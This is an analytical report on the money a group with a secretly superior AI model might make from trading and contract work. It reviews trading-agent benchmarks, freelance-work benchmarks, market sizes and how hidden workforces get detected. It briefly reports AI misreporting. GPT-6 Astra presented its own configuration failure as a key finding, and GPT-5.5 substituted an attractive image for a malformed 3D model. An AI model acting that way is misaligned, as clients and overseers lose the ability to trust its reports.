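The trading industry's revenue is much larger than Medallion's. Non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025 and banks' trading desks took in $260.7 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The total of about $375 billion is nearly double the former trader's estimate. The $1 billion a year that an AI lab might hope for would be less than 0.3% of that total.

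Sen (2026), in Reuters, gives the 2025 revenue of the three biggest non-bank firms. The newer figures come from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026) and, for Citadel Securities, from 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

| Firm | Trading revenue, 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
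| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | More than $15 billion in nine months |

Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was higher than that of any bank's trading desk, including JPMorgan's at $35.8 billion. Jane Street averaged about $158 million per trading day, fifty times as much as the impact formula allows in the example. One reason for the gap is that the firm trades in many markets at once. It is also largely a market maker, so other traders often pay the costs that the formula subtracts. And some of its revenue doesn't come from trading. Sen reports that rising valuations of its stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, lifted its profits.

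The recent figures also owe a lot to turbulent markets. Citadel Securities took in $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but only about $3.4 billion in the third, a drop that surely reflects market conditions more than a loss of skill. Revenue also overstates profit. In 2025 the firm earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of $12.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that Virtu, a smaller, publicly traded market maker, kept less than 25% of its second-quarter revenue as net income.

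A newcomer with a better model couldn't quickly take over much of this revenue. A market maker has to buy when others want to sell, and it needs enough capital to hold what it buys while the price falls. Jane Street lost an estimated $15 billion in July 2026, more than Citadel Securities took in during the whole previous year. Jane Street survived, though Fortune (2026) reports that it cut its risk and was seeking to refinance billions of dollars of debt. A group with $10 million would have failed after losing less than 0.1% of what Jane Street lost.

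Market makers also need a supply of orders. The most attractive ones come from ordinary investors, who seldom know more than the market maker, so adverse selection is low. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of American retail share trades, according to 星島日報. Market makers pay brokers to send them these orders, and the payments totalled $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged*. A newcomer without such arrangements would have to trade on the public exchanges, where more of its counterparties are professionals.

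An American firm that makes markets for brokers' customers also generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, both of which can inspect its books. It must publish statistics on how well it carries out customers' orders, and FINRA's *CITADEL SECURITIES LLC* (2026) links to that firm's reports. A group that only buys and sells through a broker avoids these requirements and can start within days or weeks, but it pays market impact rather than earning it from other traders.

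Firms can sometimes overcome these barriers. When Citadel Securities began quoting prices for interest rate swaps a little over a decade ago, critics argued that it had too little capital and lacked the lending, research and sales teams that kept clients loyal to banks. They were wrong, according to *Flow market-maker of the year*, an award profile published by Risk in 2026. But Citadel Securities was already a large, well-connected trading firm, and it had years to build the business.

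## Controlled tests of language models as traders

The profit estimates above assume an edge of 0.2% on each dollar traded, but a language model may have no edge. Researchers test for an edge by connecting a model to a trading agent, a program that gives it prices and news, prompts it for trades, and carries them out with simulated money. Some agents already trade real money for their users, but simulated trading is easier to repeat and check. The most careful test so far found no edge. A few others reported returns well above the market's, but most of these results look weaker on close examination.

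### How a test can flatter a model

Some tests replay a past period whose outcome the model may already know. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one) was 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. A live test avoids this problem, but each trading day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the test with a newer model.

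A replay can also show the agent news too early. Companies often publish results just after the New York market closes at 4 p.m. If a researcher matches headlines to prices by date, a headline from 4:05 is paired with the 4:00 price, and the agent buys at a price that was no longer available. Wang tested a simple rule on data from 2026: buy a share for a day after the company beats estimates or raises its outlook, and bet against it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared at its minute of publication and each trade waited for the next opening. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for all of the apparent profit.

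*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists such leaks among the problems that the literature often understates. Another is the extra return on shares that are hard to trade, which a simulation counts as profit although a real trader would struggle to earn it.

Luck is harder to remove. In Wang's tests, pairs of runs with the same model and period, differing only in the random seed (a number that sets a run's random choices), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. A ranking based on one run per model therefore mostly reflects luck.

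### Separating alpha from beta

Suppose an account gains 10% while the market gains 20%. Its owner may have picked shares badly, or picked them well enough but kept half the money in cash. To tell which, a researcher plots the account's daily return above cash against the market's and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of the line is beta. Alpha is where the line crosses the vertical axis, which is the account's average return above cash on days when the market only matches cash. If the account typically gains 0.52% when the market gains 1%, and loses 0.48% when the market loses 1%, its beta is 0.5 and its alpha is 0.02% a day, or about 5% a year.

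Styles of investing need the same treatment, so Wang's regression has four terms besides alpha:

R = α + b₁·market + b₂·size + b₃·growth + b₄·momentum + e

R is the account's return above cash on a given day. The market term is the return of an S&P 500 index fund above cash. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the fund, growth is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus that of the fund, and momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each b measures the account's exposure to that factor, and e is the part of that day's return left over after the other terms.

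An alpha from a short record may still be luck. The t-statistic divides alpha by its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, and researchers usually call an alpha significant when t is above about 2. For a steady alpha, t is roughly the yearly alpha divided by the yearly volatility of the leftover part of the returns, times the square root of the number of years. A trader with an alpha of 20% and a volatility of 10% would reach a t of 2 after a year, but only 0.9 after 50 trading days. To reach 2 in 50 days, the trader would need a ratio of alpha to volatility of 4.5, which is higher than the ratio needed for a hundredfold gain in six months.

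### No significant alpha in 91 runs

Wang's benchmark, released in November 2026, replays three periods of the American market: a rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agent starts with $100,000 and makes a trading decision after every fifth close. It sees price indicators and up to three recent headlines for each of 56 large companies, and can hold shares in up to ten of them. It can't borrow or bet on falling prices. Its orders go through at the next day's opening, and trading costs include a square-root charge for market impact.

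Some runs hide the companies' names and the dates to make the period harder to recognise. Wang also checked for leaks of future information by replaying the models' recorded answers in markets with random later prices and headlines. If anything the agent had seen earlier changed, there was a leak. This check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided it tested the days on which the agent made decisions.

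None of the six models' 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. The table shows average returns for the runs with hidden names and gives yearly alpha in brackets.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
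|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (+3.5%) | −3.7% (−3.0%) | +0.9% (−8.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (−1.6%) | −8.4% (−8.9%) | +13.7% (−9.2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (−1.2%) | −5.3% (−1.0%) | +16.9% (−2.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (+1.8%) | +0.4% (−0.5%) | +25.4% (+3.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (−3.2%) | +1.4% (0.0%) | +7.4% (−2.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (−8.7%) | −1.6% (+2.7%) | +10.6% (+7.7%) |
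| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, but only because they kept about half their money in cash. Their timing was poor in 2020. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A mechanical rule that buys whatever has been rising made more money than every agent in both 2020 and 2026.

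A single run could easily miss a real edge. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an alpha had to be around 14% to be significant. A run would probably have detected an alpha of 20% but missed one of 10%. Averaging over all the runs gives a stronger test. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Wang also tested the agents' individual decisions by comparing the shares in 9,101 purchases and sales with the index fund over the following five days. A sale counted as a gain if the share then did worse than the fund. The average result was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, which excludes the 0.2% edge assumed in the earlier estimates. By the same formula, even an edge of 0.09%, the top of the interval, would limit the profit from trading American shares to about $270,000 a day, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. Wang also compared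 each choice with random shares from the same industry. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, against the 50th expected by chance.

The agents used the news but gained little from it. All five models that traded regularly preferred the companies with the most positive headlines, yet a company's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next week (a rank correlation of 0.004). Wang reran two of the models without headlines, using three seeds in each period, and their returns changed by −0.3 points on average (interval −3.4 to 2.7). When the models received headlines about the wrong companies, the change was −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to 1.1). These intervals allow for a modest benefit from news, but a model that used news well should have lost more when the headlines were about the wrong companies.

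Wang's explanation is that prices move before the agent can trade. Among the ten companies with the most earnings news in 2026, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news within about an hour. But the evidence that the move had ended by then is weak. A trade made at that point and held until the next day's close still earned 0.41% on average after costs, though with only 143 events, the results varied too much to rule out chance.

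### Tests with better results

One of the biggest leads over the market came from a system that wasn't using a language model at the time. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The system was designed to have a language model assess company news in one role and the economy in another. A fixed program would then combine these assessments with price data to buy about ten shares that had recently risen the most. But throughout the account's record, simple fallback rules supplied the assessments instead, so the gain is a result for momentum investing rather than for a language model. The account was also riskier than the fund. At its worst, it was 26.8% below its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

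Jia and colleagues later simulated nearly the same months with the language model switched on. The versions with and without the model all returned between 55.5% and 58.7%, and always keeping 5% in cash worked about as well as letting the model choose how much cash to hold. The simulation also beat the account by 25.8 percentage points over the dates they share. Missed trades and leftover holdings in the account explain only part of this gap. Jia and colleagues did not run a factor regression, so it is unclear how much of the original lead came from market exposure, momentum or luck.

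Two live tests from 2025 used language models throughout. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, in which four agent designs, each running on five different models, traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether once a day during August and September. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset beat buying and holding, so the results table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that such agents consistently outperform that strategy. Sixteen of the 23 were in BioMarin, the one asset that fell, where an agent could beat holding just by staying out of the market part of the time. The best agent made 40.83% on Tesla, while holding Tesla made 46.88%.

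Ten of the 23 wins also come from a design called HedgeFundAgent. Its results are identical for all five models to a hundredth of a percent (for example, a loss of 29.15% on Tesla and a gain of 39.66% on ether). Qian and colleagues think its sixteen sub-agents smooth out the differences between models. But for every figure to match, the five models would have had to make practically the same decision every day, so a recording error seems at least as likely. The returns also leave out trading costs, and the formula gives a "hold" day a return of zero, even though the agent is supposed to keep its position.

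*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed two simulated portfolios, one divided among cash and the shares of 15 large American companies, and the other among ten Polymarket contracts. All 21 made money on shares, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%, but the results table doesn't compare these returns with an index fund's, and the test ignored trading costs. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which did best on shares but lost 33.69% on Polymarket.

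To see whether the models were only guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns with every decision taking effect a few days late. The delay lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, which suggests that the models were not only guessing there, although most of them lost money. With shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%, so the test gives no sign that the models' timing helped. Models that people rate more highly as chatbots did no better with shares (a correlation of 0.054), but with one 50-day run per model, luck could easily hide a link between ratings and returns.

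The strongest favourable evidence comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). On trading days from April 2025 to January 2026, Chen and Pu had a leading American model search the web before the market opened and rate the companies in the Russell 1000 index, which covers about 93% of the American market by value. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, bought at the opening and revised daily, gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. Chen and Pu report an alpha of 0.184% a day with a t-statistic of 2.46, a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, and trading costs of less than a tenth of the alpha. The model could not have remembered the outcomes, because it made each forecast before they happened. It showed no similar skill at picking losers, since its lowest-rated shares did about as well as the market.

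The draft has some unresolved problems. Its tables give different figures for the same results, with an alpha of 0.334% a day and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. Its estimate of beta is only about 0.3, which is strange for a fully invested portfolio of 20 large companies. This is possibly because Chen and Pu measured returns from one opening to the next, while the standard daily factors run from close to close. That mismatch would make beta look too small and some of the market's rise look like alpha. The portfolio actually beat the index by about 0.09% a day, half the reported alpha. With the same standard error, the t-statistic for that lead would be about 1.2.

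Still, this model could have had a small edge that Wang's agents lacked, because it had far more to work with. It chose its own sources, covered about a thousand companies and gave new ratings every day.

### Whether the headline effect lasted

Early tests gave conflicting results on whether ChatGPT could predict share prices. *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023) found that it did worse than older statistical methods such as logistic regression when given past prices and tweets. In the same month, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) reported in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* that it could profit from headlines. They later extended the study to GPT-4 and to headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the model's training data ended. The model labelled each headline good, bad or neutral for the company. Buying shares with good news and betting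 against those with bad news earned 0.34% a day before costs. The effect was strongest for small companies and bad news, and Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited it.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more accurate as more investors used language models. That may explain the later decline, but ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so its users can't have caused the first and largest drop. A Sharpe ratio measured over a single quarter has a standard error of about 2, so luck may account for much of the 6.54.

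Wang's data show a weak form of the same effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines had a small but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But a trader following the ratings would have had to replace 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have eliminated the profit. Wang tested only very large companies, so the effect may have lasted longer among small ones.

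### From public models to a secret one

A public model may earn no alpha in a live test because it can't forecast prices, or because other traders using the same model have already eliminated the alpha by trading on the same forecasts. The second reason would not apply to a much stronger secret model, so the failures of public models in live markets in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that a secret one would fail.

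Replays of older periods come closer to the case of a secret capability, because no trader in 2020 or 2022 had a model from 2025 or 2026. Competition from other users therefore can't explain why Wang's agents found no alpha in those periods. But the agents were small and mid-sized models. They were also given little more than price indicators and a few headlines about some of the world's most closely watched companies, and even an excellent analyst might have found no alpha with that information.

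Lopez-Lira and Tang's results are more encouraging for a private holder. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first 17 months of their test show roughly what it could have earned when no ordinary trader had it, and those were its best months. Over the whole test, GPT-4 had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and most of the basic models lost money, so models that read better apparently earned more. But much of the profit came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and can absorb little money. A sole owner of GPT-4 in 2022 might therefore have had an edge without making a fortune from it.

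More capable models may find further useful information in public text. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that models with a fixed training cutoff could extract information from older public text that was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured. This association does not show that trading on the information would be profitable, but it suggests that prices do not fully reflect public information.

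A direct test of the private case would use a model its developer had not yet released. Each day, the model would forecast the returns of several thousand companies and deposit the forecasts with an outside party before trading began. The best public model would do the same from the same documents, and both would continue after the release. If the private model led at first and its lead then shrank, competition would be the likely reason. If it never led, it was probably no better at forecasting. The test should score the separate forecasts instead of the return on a single account, because over six months one account would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach statistical significance. It should also record how much money a trader could have invested using each forecast.

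Researchers could run a similar test by training a strong model only on text from before, say, 2019 and having it trade on market data from the years that followed. Its training data would include nothing from those years, and it would face no rivals of similar ability, but it might be weaker than today's models because it would have less text to learn from.

An AI lab could run the first test on its own at little cost. If the model did well, the lab would have a good reason not to publish the result, so the lack of published successes with private models is only weak evidence that these models trade badly.

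## Contract work by AI agents: test results, market size and checks on identity

Contract work needs no starting capital, so a group with too little money to trade could begin by completing jobs for clients. Researchers can test how well this might work by giving a model jobs that freelancers have already been paid to do and asking experts whether a client would accept the results. On the closest such test, the best public model now produces acceptable work on about two jobs in five, up from one in forty in October 2025.

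### Three tests of paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project cost $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

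At the launch, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Of the failed projects, 46% were amateurish and 36% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's November figures of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

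*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons.

Newer models do much better on the published tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, reports scores of 79% to 86% for five models from 2026. The same models score 58% to 65% on Mercor's own extension of the test, which it kept private. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the published set, because Fable 5 comes last on the published tasks and first on the new ones. The new tasks may also be harder, but that wouldn't explain the change in ranking.

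SWE-Lancer, a test OpenAI released in February 2025, covers only software. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 Upwork jobs worth over $1 million in total, from small bug fixes to features priced at $32,000. In some tasks the model writes code, which has to pass tests that experienced engineers have checked. In others it acts as a manager and picks the best of several technical proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and chose correctly in 44.9% of the management ones, for notional earnings of $403,000. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on the public coding jobs.

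All three tests leave out much of what a contractor does. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Real clients forget to mention things and change their minds halfway through a job. The Remote Labor Index also excludes jobs that involve dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring or customer service.

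### Why a good average isn't enough

The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded each piece of work against a list of things a human employee would have to get right (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each got 65% of them right. In a second round, Fable 5.2 got 82% right, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65% (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

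A client usually wants every requirement met, so a model that scores 82% can still fail most jobs. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and the model meets each one with a probability of 82%, independently of the rest. It meets all 20 in only 1.9% of jobs (0.82 to the power of 20). To get half of its jobs completely right, it would need a probability of 96.6% on each requirement. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same jobs, so the share of jobs without mistakes would be higher than this calculation gives. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their points on the easier requirements.

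The failures can also be hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models for Epoch, it set their word limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague who knew the project might have caught the mistake, but a client who bought the finished report probably would not. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar pattern across 91 tasks, of which Fable 5 fully solved 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones did the obvious things but missed details that required combining several sources.

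A second AI could check the work before it goes out. The Center for AI Safety built such a checker and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on the overall pass rate of older models. It then approved 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while the human evaluators accepted only 8.3%, so more than half of the work it approved would have disappointed a client. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom because its 3D model was malformed. A checker would have had to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are still poor at operating that kind of software. Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

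Checking by a model is still useful during the job. The Center for AI Safety had a critic model send work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out, and this improved the results. But for now, a group would need people to make the final decision. The number of checkers would then limit how fast the business could grow, and each checker would learn what the model can do.

Some kinds of work need much less checking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. A group could specialise in such jobs, but so could anyone else. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, many clients will do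 such work themselves. A secret model could charge a premium mainly for jobs that public models fail at, which still include 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### How much work a newcomer could win

Work that a stranger can win in a few days is a small part of the market. According to the companies' own reports, clients spent about $4 billion through Upwork in 2024 and roughly $1.1 billion through its rival Fiverr. A freelancer can bid on the first day and receive money within weeks (Upwork pays for hourly work ten days after each work week ends). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

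The largest sums are in long contracts with companies and governments. The research firm Gartner estimated worldwide spending on IT services, which include outsourcing and much of consulting, at around $1.7 trillion for 2025. The table's figures for Accenture and India's Tata Consultancy Services, two of the largest suppliers, come from their annual reports. Those for the Philippine outsourcing industry come from The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The last column assumes a 2,000-hour working year for each worker.

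| Supplier | Yearly revenue | Workers | Revenue per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, year to August 2025 | $69.7 billion | 779,000 | $45 |
| Tata Consultancy Services, year to March 2025 | $30.2 billion | 608,000 | $25 |
| Philippine outsourcing, 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $11 |

About half of Accenture's revenue comes from consulting. Most of the Filipino workers answer calls or process paperwork. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry group's count of 1.68 million people in those jobs.

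A new company would struggle to win any of this work within six months. A bank won't give its customers' records to an unknown supplier without references from similar clients and proof that the supplier keeps data safe. In the United States, the proof is often a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an auditor checks that the supplier's security controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The buyer may then want a competitive tender and a pilot project before its lawyers agree to a contract, and may take another one to three months to pay the first invoice.

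The group could avoid some of these delays by working as a subcontractor for a supplier that already has the contracts, though the supplier would keep part of the fee and see everything the group produced. It could also buy a services firm, but it would need capital and would have to negotiate the purchase.

Call centres show how slowly even an industry very exposed to AI changes. Companies everywhere have been able to buy AI chatbots for years, and answering routine questions is among the things chatbots do best. Yet Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found in October 2026 that call-centre employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, starting in rich countries, and the latest fall was the steepest. In the Philippines, contact-centre and business-process firms still added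 about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association cited by The Straits Times.

Headcount probably understates how much of the work has moved to AI, because a company can handle more calls with the same staff. The chief executive of one operator, TaskUs, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. Companies have so far planned much smaller savings. According to Revelio Labs, TP, the world's largest call-centre operator, aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. That is less than 2% of its revenue of about €10 billion. If the industry's biggest firms, which already have the contracts, expect to save that little, a newcomer is unlikely to take over much of the work in half a year.

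### What 10,000 AI workers would bring in

Suppose the group's model can do the work of 10,000 people, each billing $50 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. At full capacity, the group would bill $1 billion a year. If it starts with no clients and adds work at a steady pace until it reaches full capacity after six months, it does the work of 5,000 people on average, for 1,000 hours each. It would bill $250 million for those 5 million hours, a quarter of the $1 billion annual rate it reaches on the last day.

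The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index earned an average of $632.60 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $22 an hour.

| Rate and payment | Received in six months |
|---|---|
| $50 an hour, paid at once | $250 million |
| $50 an hour, paid a month late | $174 million |
| $22 an hour, paid at once | $110 million |
| $11 an hour, paid at once | $55 million |

The group would have to pay for computing out of these sums. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At the freelancers' average rate and length of job, $110 million means about 173,000 accepted projects. If clients accept 41.3% of what they receive and pay nothing for the rest, the group has to attempt about 419,000 projects. At $150 each, these would cost $63 million, leaving $47 million for everything else. At July's success rate of 15.8%, the computing could have cost $164 million, so the group would have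 lost money. A secret model that succeeded 80% of the time would need only $32 million of computing at the same price per project, and far fewer clients would be dissatisfied.

The group's $250 million would also be an eighth of everything that clients spend on Upwork in half a year, and its share would reach a quarter by the final week. Competing for that much work would push prices down. The site also has too few well-paid jobs. In 2024 it had about 830,000 active clients, who spent an average of $4,800 each, so the group would need the entire yearly budget of about 52,000 of them.

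Even with an excellent model, a group would therefore more plausibly earn tens of millions of dollars at most in its first six months on open marketplaces. That is still a lot for a group that started with almost nothing, and more than the $27 million that the trader who started with $10 million might have after six good months.

### How employers and prosecutors found North Korea's remote workers

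Thousands of North Koreans have taken remote IT jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. This is the best-documented case of a hidden workforce selling contract work on a large scale. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2024 that the scheme brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. The American government said in 2022 that a single worker could earn over $300,000 a year, and a team over $3 million.

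The figures in court records are smaller but firmer. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged 14 people over two North Korean-run companies that had employed at least 130 IT workers and taken in at least $88 million over about six years, some of it by extorting employers with stolen data. That is around $113,000 per worker per year. In July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an American who had helped such workers get jobs at 309 companies, to eight and a half years in prison. Those jobs had brought in about $17 million.

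Employers usually noticed something odd about the person or the computer rather than the work. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 sent a laptop to a new software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The laptop began loading malicious software almost as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's monitoring system raised an alarm, the engineer gave evasive answers, and the company cut off the laptop the same evening. Amazon caught a contractor's employee in 2025 because the worker's keystrokes arrived a fraction of a second too late for someone supposedly in the United States.

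Freelance sites can see patterns that a single employer cannot. The US government's 2022 warning listed several, including accounts that stayed logged in for days at a time, several freelancers using one internet address, nearly identical documents from supposedly different people, and many bids but few acceptances. Prosecutors could also trace payments and paperwork. Chapman's scheme used the identities of 68 Americans and created false tax debts in their names. Investigators who searched Chapman's home found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the company and identity linked to each.

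These cases show that thousands of workers with false identities give banks, tax offices and employers thousands of chances to find a mismatch. A group that billed clients for the hours of people who did not exist would face the same checks. It would also be committing fraud, which prosecutors could prove without understanding the model. The cases are a poor guide to how soon clients would notice a secret AI capability, because the workers had no unusual ability. Many were simply competent enough to keep their jobs for months or years.

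A registered company that sold AI work openly under its own name would have none of these problems, but it would have told every client that it uses AI, and its sales would all appear under one name.

### What a client could tell from the work

Speed alone would now do little to expose the group's secret capability. A client who posts a job that would take a person 11 hours and gets it back in 20 minutes would naturally conclude that the contractor used a public model. The group would have to charge a fixed price per job, because an honest hourly bill for 20 minutes would come to almost nothing. Most clients of an AI contractor would expect a fixed price anyway.

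Most clients would not notice the volume of work, because each sees only its own jobs, but the marketplace sees every job. A company doing the work of thousands of people would be among the site's largest sellers within weeks, and freelancers who kept losing bids to it would start asking about it. Neither the marketplace nor the freelancers could tell from the volume alone whether the company had a better model or just a lot of computers and low prices.

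Uniform quality is more informative to a client that buys in bulk. Human workers have good and bad days and lay out their spreadsheets differently, while copies of one model tend to share habits and mistakes. If the model misunderstands a tax rule, the same error may appear in every set of accounts it prepares, and a single complaint could then lead to hundreds of refunds.

The difficulty of the completed jobs is the strongest clue that a contractor is using a secret model. A client who has watched Fable 5.2 fail at a project will be surprised when an unknown contractor delivers good work the next morning. One such success might be the work of a skilled person, but a long run of them across architecture, animation and software would be hard to explain without a better model. Rival labs could check for this cheaply. A typical project in the Remote Labor Index costs $200, so for $20,000 a lab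 could post a hundred jobs that its own best model fails and see how many come back finished.

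## Records of AI trading with real money

Language models have traded real money since at least 2025, mostly in small cryptocurrency accounts, most of which have lost money. Some professional funds that rely on machine learning have done much better, but they publish few details, so it is hard to tell how much of their profit comes from AI.

### Two fleets of trading agents

The largest public record comes from DX Research Group, which runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its systems. In DX Terminal Pro, users put real ether into 3,505 accounts, and an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model managed each account for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no business or product behind them.

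The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16% of accounts made a profit. Users as a group still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so presumably the larger accounts either did much better than the typical one or hardly traded. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even on buying and selling it.

Because every account used the same model, the agents often crowded into the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought a coin called FEET within one hour. A group running thousands of copies of a secret model would need to coordinate them to keep them from bidding up each other's prices.

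DX's later system, DXAP, let users set up their own agents to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange. Between 500 and 599 agents took part from June to August 2026, with around 100 active at a time. Most traded simulated money at live prices. Only 5,035 trades, of $14 to $2,000 each, used real money, and Barton and colleagues report no separate return for these trades.

By 26 July the agents had lost $217,000 in total. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees, although their simulated orders had no market impact. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of the exchange's ordinary customers. (The sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders.)

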